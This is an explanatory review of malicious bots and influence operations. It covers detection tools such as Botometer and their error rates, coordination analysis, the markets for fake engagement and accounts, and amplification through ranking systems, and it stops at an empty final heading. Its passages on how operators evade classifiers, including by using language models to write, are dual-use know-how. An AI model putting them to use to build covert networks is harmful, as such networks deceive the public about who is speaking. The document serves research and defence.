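# The social impact of malicious bots and influence operations: evidence on amplification, elections and public trust

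## Bots, fake accounts and influence operations

Malicious bots are social media accounts run wholly or largely by software to mislead people. In politics, they are usually used for amplification, which means making posts or politicians look more popular than they are through likes, shares, comments and follows. Campaigns often combine them with fake accounts that people operate by hand, and sometimes with real people who are paid to post. An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to sway public debate or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it. Governments, parties and private firms have all run them. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) observed in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* that the claim that bots manipulate voters was no longer controversial. There is plenty of evidence that influence operations exist, but much of the public argument mistakes this for evidence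 that they change votes.

### The accounts

Not all bots are deceptive. News organisations use them to post headlines, and activists in Latin America have used them to rally people against corruption. An early example of malicious use came in a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, when someone used a small network of automated Twitter accounts to smear one of the candidates.

A fake account is one that misrepresents who runs it, whether software or a person posts from it. Researchers often call the human-run kind a sockpuppet. The Cuban term *ciberclarias*, or "cyber catfish", refers to people whom the Communist Party reportedly pays to run fake pro-government profiles.

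Some accounts combine automation with human control and are usually called cyborgs. According to a review by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, operators may switch an account back and forth between software and manual control to evade a platform's defences or to focus on a new issue. A cyborg can also be a real person's account. In the British general election of 2017, volunteers let software send political messages from their own profiles. There is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes an account a cyborg, and someone who schedules a week of posts in advance arguably qualifies.

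A troll farm is an organisation that employs people to run fake accounts. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, Russia, where hundreds of paid bloggers reportedly wrote under invented names.

Paid influencers deceive their audience by hiding who is paying them. Their accounts and followers are genuine, so a search for fake accounts would not find them. Microsoft uses the name Storm-1516 for a Russian operation that spreads invented news stories and videos partly through such influencers.

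### The operations

In *Trends in Online Influence Efforts*, Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt (2020), part of a Princeton group that keeps a database of influence operations, define them by three criteria. An operation must be a coordinated campaign by a state, or by the ruling party in an autocracy, to affect a specific aspect of politics at home or abroad. It must run through media channels, including social media. Its content must also appear to come from inside the target country or, when a government targets its own citizens, from ordinary users. The Russian campaign in Libya that began in 2018 meets all three criteria. Its operators used fake Facebook accounts to simulate local support for the Libyan National Army, ran pages that looked like Libyan news outlets, and set up a printed newspaper.

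An influence operation deceives people about who is behind its content, even if the content is entirely true. Spreading accurate facts through fake accounts posing as Libyans is therefore an influence operation, while a state broadcaster that lies under its own name is not running one because it doesn't hide the source.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together, with fake accounts at the centre, to mislead people about who they are. In early 2025 it removed a network that operated from Romania and targeted Romanians on several platforms, according to its *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). The rule applies regardless of what the accounts post. An earlier version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", but the current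 version has dropped that condition. Meta's category is therefore now somewhat broader than influence operations, and counts from different years may not measure quite the same thing.

### Why everything gets called a bot

Before social media, programmers already used "bot" for the crawlers that index web pages, for chat programs and for home computers that criminals had hijacked to send spam. Gorwa and Guilbeault trace the misuse of one popular statistic to these multiple meanings. Writers on political manipulation sometimes quote security companies' estimates that bots create more than half of all web traffic, but the figure refers mainly to crawlers and similar programs, which don't communicate with voters.

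After 2016, journalists began to use "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably. This habit has done damage, though it is understandable because a reader can rarely tell whether a script or an employee wrote a given post.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, ran the Hamilton 68 dashboard from August 2017 to December 2018. It showed posts from more than 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence activity. Reporters and politicians treated it as a live feed of Russian bots. Its makers objected in the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* that it was not a bot tracker, because some accounts were automated, some were trolls and some were real users, many of them outside Russia. The Alliance's later *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard* acknowledged that the list included genuine Americans and that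 staff had not checked every account individually. A hashtag's appearance on the dashboard was therefore not evidence that Russia had started it. The makers blame careless readers and are partly right, but the dashboard was always likely to be misread because its list of accounts was secret and mixed state operatives with sincere sympathisers.

Ordinary users use the word "bot" even more loosely, and many have come to use it to dismiss an opponent's opinion. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, gathered 22 million English-language Twitter replies containing "bot", from 2007 to 2022, and trained a language model to identify some 9 million in which one user accused another of being one. Up to 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" included "software" and "script". From 2017, they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". The researchers then used Botometer,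 a widely used detection program, to check 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused. More of them scored as human than as automated, and after 2017 the number of accusers had almost no relation to the score (a rank correlation of 0.08). Botometer makes mistakes, and the sample excluded accounts that Twitter had already deleted, which probably removed some real bots, but neither problem affects the finding about vocabulary.

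Governments can use a loose definition of "fake account" to have critics removed. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite Vietnam, which pressed Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had criticised the government. A rule that targets only automation is too narrow, because it doesn't cover people who are paid to post manually.

### Effort, reach and effect

Claims about influence operations conflate effort, reach and effect. Effort is how many accounts and posts an operation produces. Reach is how many real people see them. Effect is how seeing them changes those people.

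Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tramline, and an opponent of the line hires a contractor who sets up 500 fake accounts posing as residents and publishes 20,000 posts in a month. These figures measure the operation's effort. Once the platform has found the network, it can count both from its records of the accounts and their posts.

The posts collect 400,000 views, but only 6,000 of the city's voters see even one post. Most of the views come from the contractor's other accounts and from users who live elsewhere, and a few enthusiasts account for much of the rest. A public view counter doesn't show how many voters saw the posts. To find out, a researcher needs either the platform's records of what it showed to whom, with the fake viewers removed, or a panel of real voters who agree to share their feeds.

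A survey finds that 70 per cent of those 6,000 people voted against the tram, compared with 52 per cent of voters across the city. This difference is not evidence that the contractor changed votes, because the fake accounts had spent the month in groups whose members already hated the tram and would have voted no anyway. Finding the effect requires a comparison with similar voters who did not see the posts, ideally with chance deciding who saw them, and a measure of opinion before and after. If this comparison showed that the operation changed 60 votes, and the tram lost by 5,000, then the operation was real but did not decide the result.

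View counts can also understate how many people see a story. If a local newspaper had picked up one of the contractor's stories, far more people would have seen it than the view count showed. A small audience on the platform limits the effect a story can have there, but the story could still influence people through other routes, such as news coverage.

There is less evidence on how many people influence operations reach than on what operators attempt, and less still on whether the operations change views or behaviour. According to Princeton SPIA's *Just How Influential Are Foreign Governments’ Social Influence Campaigns?* (2024), an announcement from the university's school of public affairs, researchers had mostly described what foreign states tried or counted who saw it, and had rarely examined whether views or behaviour changed. Greene (2025) noted in *Countering foreign influence on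 elections and democracy requires more—not less—research* that work on reach had largely examined a single campaign, at one time, on one platform. Operators can easily display their effort, and they have good reason to, since they must report success to whoever pays them. The Romanian network is an example of effort rather than reach, because Meta removed it before it had built a real audience.

### From 2010 to the present

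A year after the Massachusetts smear, a bot campaign flooded the hashtags that Russian activists were using to organise around an election on Twitter, drowning out their discussion. Both episodes were, or appeared to be, domestic. The foreign operation that made the subject famous was run by the Internet Research Agency, which was active on Twitter from 2013 and later spread to Facebook, YouTube and Instagram. Around the 2016 American election, its staff posed as Americans on both sides of political disputes, running accounts for Black Lives Matter and for the pro-police slogan Blue Lives Matter. Fulde-Hardy and François (2024), in *IGP Releases New Dataset of Online Foreign Information Operations Targeting Elections*, credit that campaign with starting a field of study.

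More operations followed. An early analysis of the Princeton data in Lawfare, an online publication on security and law, counted 29 distinct Russian operations under way in 2017. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who helped to build the database, puts the peak in 2018. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), a summary from a British security research centre, reports a talk he gave in October 2025. By 2023, he said, only Russia and China were starting new foreign campaigns. Most states had stopped using the method abroad, but many used it at home, including democracies such as Mexico. For example, JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) reports that in February 2023 Meta announced it had taken down networks linked to governments or ruling parties in Cuba, Serbia and Bolivia, all of which had targeted the opposition in their own countries.

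The decline is uncertain because the database relies on published reports, and operations often come to light years late. When Martin and colleagues updated it in 2020, they added 23 foreign efforts, of which only three, all Russian, had started in 2019. The other 20 were older cases that the previous edition had missed or that had newly surfaced. The most recent years will therefore always look quieter than they were. The 2018 peak has remained through such corrections, but there has been less time to correct the "only Russia and China" finding.

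Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes operations from France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine as well as Russia. Most of the conflict with Shapiro's count may be due to definitions, since Meta counts any covert network, whoever runs it and whether its audience is foreign or domestic, while Shapiro counts campaigns by states. Iran is harder to explain this way. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had already described an Iranian operation at an early stage, though an operation's location in Iran does not by itself prove that the state ordered it.

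The number of influence operations is a crude measure of effort. The peer-reviewed edition of one dataset, *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts Dataset* (2023), lists 78 foreign and 25 domestic efforts between 2011 and early 2021, and the foreign count had reached 107 by September 2024. Each entry counts as one, however many accounts it used. Meta reports that the people behind Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation it tracks, have moved from one high-volume campaign to a series of smaller ones. That change would raise the count even if total output fell.

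### Who runs them, and for what

State influence operations get most of the attention, partly because researchers set out to count them, but political parties run similar operations. In India, both the governing Bharatiya Janata Party and the opposition Congress have long used them, according to IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict. The Princeton database excludes party operations because a party in a democracy is not the state, so its domestic figures understate how common influence operations are.

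Private firms and freelancers also sell influence operations. Martin and colleagues found that Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates relied on marketing firms more than Russia, China or Iran did. Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Online Influence Campaigns*, cite an estimate of about $60 million in contracts for such firms between 2009 and 2020, which is probably too low. Smaller customers can buy these services from freelancers. In 2017, researchers who approached freelance botnet operators in Russia were quoted €2,000 for 15,000 tweets and retweets.

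Spammers and fraudsters want money and may have no political aims. The young Macedonians who ran fake news sites around the 2016 American election did it for the advertising revenue. But commercial and political operations overlap. One botnet that promoted the far-right party AfD in Germany's 2017 election also pushed commercial and pornographic material. In 2026 Meta reported about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes someone was holding until they were old enough to look legitimate. Meta lists them under fraud, but a buyer could presumably use them just as well for political purposes.

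Political clients often have goals other than persuasion. The bots that swamped the Russian hashtags in 2011 made it harder for people to find each other, without arguing for anything. Some of the Internet Research Agency's posts to Black Americans seem intended to lower turnout. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained* that the goal is sometimes to make people disengage from a topic altogether. A survey that asked only which candidate people preferred would not detect the success of such an operation.

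## How fake accounts are detected and counted

Social media platforms can check the devices and internet addresses behind an account but share little of that data, so academic researchers have to infer automation or deception from the account's public activity. Some methods score each account on how closely it resembles known bots. Others look for groups of accounts whose behavior is too similar to be coincidental. Researchers have found real operations with both approaches, but they have had far less success estimating how many bots there are.

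### Classifying single accounts

An early rule of thumb from researchers at Oxford treated any account that tweeted 50 or more times a day as automated. Machine learning has largely replaced such rules, and the best-known classifier is Botometer, which a group at Indiana University first released as BotOrNot. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes how an early version worked.

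The program first downloads up to 200 of an account's latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mention it. It turns these into 1,150 numbers, called features. Some describe the profile, such as the account's age or the number of digits in its name. Others cover the gaps between posts, the wording and emotional tone, the accounts it interacts with, and the network of retweets around it.

To train the classifier, Varol and colleagues started with about 15,000 bots that an earlier team had caught with decoy accounts, and 16,000 human accounts. They used a random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees, to find the patterns of features that best separate the two groups. The program gives each new account a score between 0 and 1. To count bots, researchers have to pick a threshold and classify every account that scores above it as a bot.

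The scores reached an AUC of 0.95 on the decoy data, meaning that a randomly chosen bot outscored a randomly chosen human 95 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 0.85 on newer accounts, which the researchers and four volunteers had labelled by hand, and recovered to 0.94 once the researchers added those accounts to the training data. Such a classifier is good at recognising the kinds of bot it was trained on, and bot operators have an incentive to build other kinds. The hand labels were also unreliable. Annotators spent about half a minute on each account, and any two of them agreed only 75 per cent of the time.

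Botometer tended to wrongly flag unusually active people, people who tweeted in several languages, organisations whose staff shared an account, and people who posted to Twitter through an app on another platform. Because it measures only automation, it should correctly give a low score to a troll farm employee who types every post by hand.

### Looking for coordination

An operation usually needs several accounts to push the same material, which leaves a pattern even when each account looks normal. Coordination detection looks for that pattern without first deciding whether any account is a bot.

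Take three accounts and three news articles. Account A has shared the first article four times, the second three times and the third never, so a researcher can represent it as the list (4, 3, 0). Account B is (2, 2, 0) and account C is (1, 0, 4). Cosine similarity measures how far two such lists point in the same direction. The researcher multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths (the length being the square root of the sum of the squared entries):

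similarity of A and B = (4×2 + 3×2 + 0×0) / (5 × √8) = 14 / 14.14 = 0.99

The similarity between A and C is 4 / (5 × √17), or 0.19. A value of 1 means two accounts shared the same articles in the same proportions, and 0 means they had none in common. B matches A closely even though B posts less, because the measure depends only on proportions.

The researcher repeats this for every pair of accounts and keeps only the links above some threshold, say 0.9. Coordinated accounts then appear as dense clusters, and someone has to read what they posted. The same procedure works with retweets, hashtags, images or posting times instead of articles. Researchers usually give less weight to widely shared items, since two accounts can easily link to the day's biggest story without coordinating.

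Comparing accounts for similarity can link unrelated ones by coincidence. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a million still creates 50 false links. A more serious problem is that real people also coordinate. The British campaign volunteers who automated their own profiles in 2017 would form as tight a cluster as a contractor's fake accounts posing as residents. Similarity is evidence of a common source, but investigators need other evidence, such as stolen profile photographs, to show that the accounts misrepresent who runs them.

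The method can also miss accounts that share a strategy but don't look alike. Varol and colleagues pointed out that such accounts may target different groups and operate separately. Detection also depends on the choice of trace. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a detector for synchronised retweeting, which would probably be useless against bots that only follow people.

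### The base-rate problem

A detector that classifies most accounts correctly can still be wrong about half of those it flags. Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of bots but wrongly flags 5 per cent of humans. It flags 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 humans, so only 49 per cent of the 925 flagged accounts are bots. A researcher who reported the flagged share, 9.25 per cent, as the share of bots would nearly double the true figure.

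Someone who knows the two error rates can undo this. The flagged share is the bot share times 0.90, plus the human share times 0.05. Solving for the bot share gives:

bot share = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

The correction recovers the true 5 per cent, but it doesn't identify which of the 925 accounts are bots. It also works only if the error rates hold for the population under study. In a population with no bots, a classifier might wrongly flag 9.25 per cent of people because many of them tweet in a language it handles badly. A researcher who assumed the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate would apply the same formula and again report that 5 per cent were bots.

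To measure the error rates again, researchers have to check accounts by hand, including some that the classifier labelled as human. This is tedious when bots are rare. In the first example, 50 of the 9,075 unflagged accounts are bots, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one on average.

Botometer's real error rates were worse than those in the example. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested it on accounts that should have been easy to classify: American and German national politicians, bots that openly described themselves as bots, and a set that Botometer's makers had labelled. They resampled these to imitate a population with 15 per cent bots and flagged accounts scoring above 0.76, a threshold used in an earlier study of German politics. Of the flagged accounts, 59 per cent were bots and the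 rest were people, and the tool missed about 80 per cent of the bots. Counting the flagged accounts would have put bots at about 5 per cent of the population, a third of the true share. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, only about 24 per cent of the flagged accounts were bots.

An account's score could also change from day to day. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected scores daily for three months in 2019, and 27 per cent of the accounts in their main set of self-declared bots were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. A study that collected scores on only one day could have identified a different set of accounts as bots a week later.

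### How many Twitter accounts were bots?

The most quoted academic estimate is that 9 to 15 per cent of Twitter accounts were bots. Varol and colleagues produced it by scoring about 14 million accounts from late 2015. They included only accounts that tweeted in English, had posted at least 200 times, and had averaged about one tweet a day over three months. Models trained on older bots caught with decoy accounts gave the 9 per cent figure, while models trained on newer hand-labelled accounts gave up to 15 per cent.

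The range is not a full margin of error, because it leaves out the classifier's mistakes. When Varol and colleagues weighted their first model's results to match the wider sample, it agreed with the human annotators on 86 per cent of accounts. By the annotators' standard, it therefore misclassified about 14 per cent of accounts, which made its mistakes roughly as common as the bots it was meant to count. People mistaken for bots and bots mistaken for people may partly cancel out in the total, but they might not. The researchers also thought that 15 per cent might be too low, because the most sophisticated bots could have fooled the annotators as well.

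Twitter gave lower figures. In 2014 it told the American financial regulator that between 5 and 8.5 per cent of its users were bots. In 2022, when Elon Musk was negotiating to buy the company, it put the share at under 5 per cent of its "monetizable" users, roughly those it could show advertising to. Musk maintained that the true number was much higher. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that platforms keep their detection methods secret and may have an incentive to misstate how common bots are.

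The academic and company figures are shares of different groups of users, so they conflict less than they seem to. Many people read Twitter but rarely post. The company's figure included them, as potential customers for advertisers, but the academic sample did not. Suppose a quarter of users posted often, 12 per cent of those were bots, and none of the rest were. Bots would then make up 3 per cent of all users, and both estimates would be correct. Nobody outside the company could check whether the real numbers were like this.

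Later estimates for the whole platform still left the share of fake accounts uncertain. Emilio Ferrara's survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) found published figures between about 9 and 21 per cent, with an average of about 12.5. Those figures cover accounts that engage in spam as Twitter defined it, whether or not they are automated. The average is also less reliable than it looks, because at least two of the studies in the survey used Botometer, and averaging does not remove an error that the studies share. All these figures describe Twitter before Musk bought it, so they do not measure X today.

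### The charge that the bots were people

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argued that the usual way of counting bots is circular. Moving the threshold can produce almost any share of bots, so choosing one amounts to assuming how common bots are before measuring it. Botometer's makers also offered a second score, the probability that an account is automated, but it started from the assumption that 15 per cent of accounts are bots, a figure taken from the earlier Botometer study.

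In April 2018, Botometer classed 47 per cent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots at the commonly used threshold of 0.5. A year later the rate had dropped to 0.4 per cent, possibly because Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans.

Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study of German party followers, which had reported that 9.9 per cent were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold in May 2019, they got 51.8 per cent. A change in Botometer's scoring is a likelier explanation than a fivefold increase in bots while the parties were losing followers. They took 109 accounts at regular intervals from the list of 270,572 that Botometer had flagged, inspected each by hand, and found no bots. One account belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account, and more than a fifth of the accounts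 had tweeted only once.

Their best evidence concerns a study of tweets about vaccines, because they were given its full list of 197,971 supposed bots. Of 121 sampled accounts that still existed, 116 were human with no sign of automation, and the other five were harmless. Many belonged to doctors and health researchers. Others were included because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, and the appeal contained the word "vaccinations".

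These findings seriously undermine those studies, but Gallwitz and Kreil's wider conclusion, that nobody had yet shown them a credible malicious social bot, goes further than the evidence. Eleven of the 132 vaccine accounts they sampled had disappeared, and deleted accounts are the most likely to have been bots. Finding no bots in a sample of 109 is also statistically compatible with about 3 per cent of the flagged German followers being bots, or some 7,000 accounts. Because they inspected only flagged accounts, they could not find any bots that Botometer had missed.

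Hays and colleagues at MIT examined the public datasets on which researchers train and test bot detectors, to find out why the detectors score well in published tests but badly elsewhere. In one of the most widely used datasets, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98 per cent accuracy. Asking whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake" worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on spotting natural disasters through Twitter. In another dataset, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82 per cent accuracy, five percentage points below the best published model, because the dataset's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

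A detector that learns such quirks should fail on data without them, and most did. When Hays and colleagues trained a model on all the other datasets and tested it on the one with the verified accounts, it scored 55 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. The approach scored up to 84 per cent on a few other datasets, but most of these shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

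### What the detector builders answer

Cresci and colleagues, who include some of Botometer's makers, replied to both critiques. They consider it unfair to judge a general detector on politicians' accounts, which social media teams often run, or to compare it with a simple rule fitted to one dataset. They object that the critics condemn a whole field after testing only classifiers trained on labelled examples, leaving out methods that look for groups of accounts. They add that researchers had been publishing warnings about these limits since 2013, so the critics were wrong to treat the field as complacent.

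Researchers disagree partly because they define bots differently. Many detectors classify a partly automated account as a bot, while Gallwitz and Kreil treated people who cross-post from Instagram as ordinary users. Botometer's developers have suggested that some of the German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test also used automation. But when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians Botometer had wrongly flagged, they found signs of automation for only one, whose Facebook posts were automatically copied to Twitter, and most of the others had been inactive.

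Cresci and colleagues argue that quirks in the datasets are unavoidable. Bots come in networks, each run by one operator, so the accounts in a network resemble one another in ways that other bots do not. Nobody can draw a random sample of all bots when an unknown number are hiding. This is a good defence of the people who built the datasets but not of the counts, because correcting a count for base rates requires the classifier's error rates, which cannot be known for bots that nobody has found.

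The developers of bot detectors have a stronger case when they defend detection as a way of finding particular networks. Platforms have removed accounts after researchers identified them, and in other cases a platform independently removed accounts that matched a study's findings. A list with many false positives can still be a useful starting point for an investigation if someone checks it. Cresci and colleagues, who describe bot detection as "nowhere near to being a solved problem", themselves recommend checking some of any detector's output by hand.

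### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use old tools and old data, partly because X ended their free data access in 2023. *Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) applied a lighter version of Botometer to more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics from 2018 to 2022. It reported results at three bot-score thresholds, and the findings changed with the threshold. At 0.5 and 0.7, the accounts classified as bots were emotionally flatter than humans, but at 0.9 they showed more extreme emotional swings than humans did. The share of replies among their tweets rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent after the 2018 election, but only at the 0.9 threshold. The three groups may contain different kinds of bot, or different mixtures of bots and misclassified humans, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

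Meanwhile, fake accounts have changed. According to MediaWell, the Social Science Research Council's research review, one comparison found that bots and humans had clearly different activity patterns in the 2016 American campaign but strikingly similar ones by 2018. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American security company Two Six Technologies, analyses pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Over that period, the accounts halved their output and posted at a slower pace. More of the pro-Russian accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. Operators also reused old accounts for new campaigns. Classifiers have relied on posting rate, daily rhythm and account age, and these habits make each of those features less useful.

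Two Six Technologies counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country. Its models had an average precision of 86 per cent (the share of flagged accounts that were correct) and an average recall of 83 per cent (the share of target accounts that were flagged). If those rates held on X at large, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out, because 10,000 flagged accounts would include 8,600 of about 10,400 target accounts. The count is more useful than a share of all users because it refers to a defined kind of account. It is probably a minimum, however, because a company can measure recall only against fake accounts it already knows about, and because the count excludes accounts that post solely about another country's politics, as the Internet Research Agency's fake Americans often did.

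Language models also make it harder to detect fake accounts by their writing. Botometer's features include the length, variety and grammar of an account's tweets, and an operator with a language model can give every account its own fluent style. Ferrara's *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, first published in 2023, predicted that methods that depend on wording might work less well for this reason, and recommended looking for signs of coordination in networks and behaviour. Cresci and colleagues state that AI-powered bots already evade current detection models, but give no error rate. The averages from Two Six Technologies do not help here because they combine accounts that use AI to write with those that don't.

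Some forms of coordination detection are likely to hold up better. Searching for identical or nearly identical posts fails once a model has reworded each one. Searching for shared links, common retweet targets or matching times can still work, because an operator who wants to make one story look popular needs many accounts to push it, however they phrase it. Operators can avoid this detection by spreading the work over more time and more targets, but they then lose some of the amplification they wanted.

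## How fake accounts amplify content

Fake likes, shares and comments are cheap, and most platforms leave most of them in place. They make a post look popular, but the post still has to reach real people. Operators try several ways to do this, and researchers disagree about how well they work.

### The market for fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has tested the market for fake engagement since 2019 by buying it for its own posts and checking how much the platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the round that ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts from them, and ordered engagement from ten sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025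 shares, and identified 30,011 separate fake accounts that had delivered this engagement.

The engagement from the 30,000 fake accounts cost a few hundred euros at most, but the exact price is unclear. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give it as €252, but elsewhere they give the same figure for a separate test with paid advertisements. That test's itemised costs were €130 for the advertisements and €121 for fake comments on them, a total of €251, so the €252 is probably the cost of the advertising test. They also mention ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers, worth about $230 in total.

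The team checked the accounts after five weeks, and tracked the engagement for four.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give TikTok's figure as 83.13 per cent in their text but 68.13 per cent in their table, probably because of a typing error. The higher figure fits better with their text, which groups TikTok with Instagram among the weaker performers.

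On average, the platforms removed 50.4 per cent of the accounts, compared with 13 per cent in 2024. This is an improvement, but the average gives each platform equal weight, and it would be 43 per cent without VKontakte, a Russian network.

Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its likes. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70 per cent of their engagement, while Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts and left all of their engagement. Removal also comes too late to stop a buyer who needs a post to look popular for only a day or two. Sellers delivered about 76.5 per cent of the engagement within 72 hours, down from 96 per cent the year before. Reporting the accounts made little difference, as no platform removed more than a quarter of those the researchers reported.

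In the advertising test, the team ran advertisements from purchased fake accounts and got 206,234 views for €130. Many of these viewers were presumably real, because the team bought comments but not views, and the platforms distributed the advertisements. A fake account with an advertising budget can therefore reach people without bots.

Most of the other content the 30,011 accounts promoted was commercial, including many cryptocurrency scams. Some of the accounts also followed Indian politicians, pages critical of Argentina's president, or channels that praised China's armed forces. This doesn't prove that the politicians or governments paid for the support. Accounts for hire serve many customers, and their operators may also have them follow well-known pages so that the accounts look normal.

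Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced four of the ten payments to sellers' accounts. One seller, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months, or roughly $390 per payment. Another had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments, or roughly $95 each. These totals are minimums because sellers can easily use other accounts, but they suggest that the trade depends on many small orders.

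### What a fake account costs

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and people who want to register accounts in bulk can buy numbers for this purpose. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a daily index of the price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification.

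Prices also vary by platform. A verification cost about $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.11 for TikTok, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. A working account costs more than this because many attempts fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large supplier and over 90 per cent with another. At 21 per cent, a buyer needs nearly five attempts per account on average.

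The team also examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp, but the team found no such rise on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. The researchers argue that operators need local numbers on the two messaging apps because users can see which country a phone number comes from, whereas a Facebook account registered anywhere can post about any election. This is plausible, and influence operations may well be behind the extra demand. But the price data don't identify the buyers, and fraudsters or ordinary campaigns that want to send bulk messages might also buy more numbers before an election.

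### Why most fake sharing dies out

Suppose that 1,000 fake accounts share a story. Few real people follow them, so only 20 real users see the story and share it. Each real share then leads, on average, to another 0.5 real shares. The 20 lead to 10 more, those to 5, and so on:

real shares = 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.5) = 40

The counter under the story shows 1,040 shares, of which 1,000 are fake and 40 are real. If the operator doubles the order to 2,000 fake shares, the story will probably get at most 80 real ones.

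If *s* real people share a story at the start and each real share leads to *r* more, the total number of real shares is *s* / (1 − *r*), as long as *r* is below 1. With *s* at 20 and *r* at 0.9, the total is 200. If *r* is 1 or above, the story keeps spreading until it runs out of people who might share it. Buying more fake shares raises *s* slightly but doesn't change *r*, which depends mostly on the story and the people who see it.

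In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) collected every public tweet that linked to 389,569 articles from 120 dubious websites. They found that most of the articles went unnoticed, while a small number spread very widely. To get more than the 40 real shares in the example, an operator has to show the story to many more real people at the start or make the people who see it more willing to share it.

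### Ranking and trending systems

Platforms decide what to show a user partly by using earlier reactions to predict what the user will react to. Fake likes and comments might therefore cause a platform to show a post to people who follow none of the fake accounts. Trending lists offer a similar opportunity because they pick out terms that many accounts have suddenly started to use. If a platform's ranking system promoted the story in the example and 2,000 real people shared it as a result, the total would be 4,000 rather than 40, even with the same *r*.

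There is good evidence that engagement can change what a ranking shows. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combined an experiment on participants with a simulation of a ranking that gave extra weight to active reactions. People with more extreme views reacted more, which pushed the content they liked up the ranking, and people with milder views then began to interact with it. Facebook increased the weight of active reactions in a 2018 update to its News Feed. A group of fake accounts that reacts constantly might have the same influence as the people with more extreme views in the experiment.

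Ranking systems can also favour an operator's content without any fake engagement. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit of X during the 2024 American election campaign that used 1,120 test accounts to compare the algorithmic "For You" feed with a feed of only the accounts that each one followed. Toxic content was 80 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed for left-leaning test accounts, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning ones. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites other audits that found X's timeline favoured emotionally charged and divisive posts. An operator's posts of this kind may therefore reach more people than dull posts with the same number of fake likes.

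None of this research tested what happens when someone adds fake engagement to a live ranking system. Platforms can leave likes from accounts they distrust visible but ignore them when ranking content, so the engagement that was not removed in the Riga experiment may have had little influence on ranking. Fake engagement could plausibly amplify content by raising its ranking, and this could be the most powerful route of all, but there is very little direct evidence of how often it works.

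### Popularity as a cue

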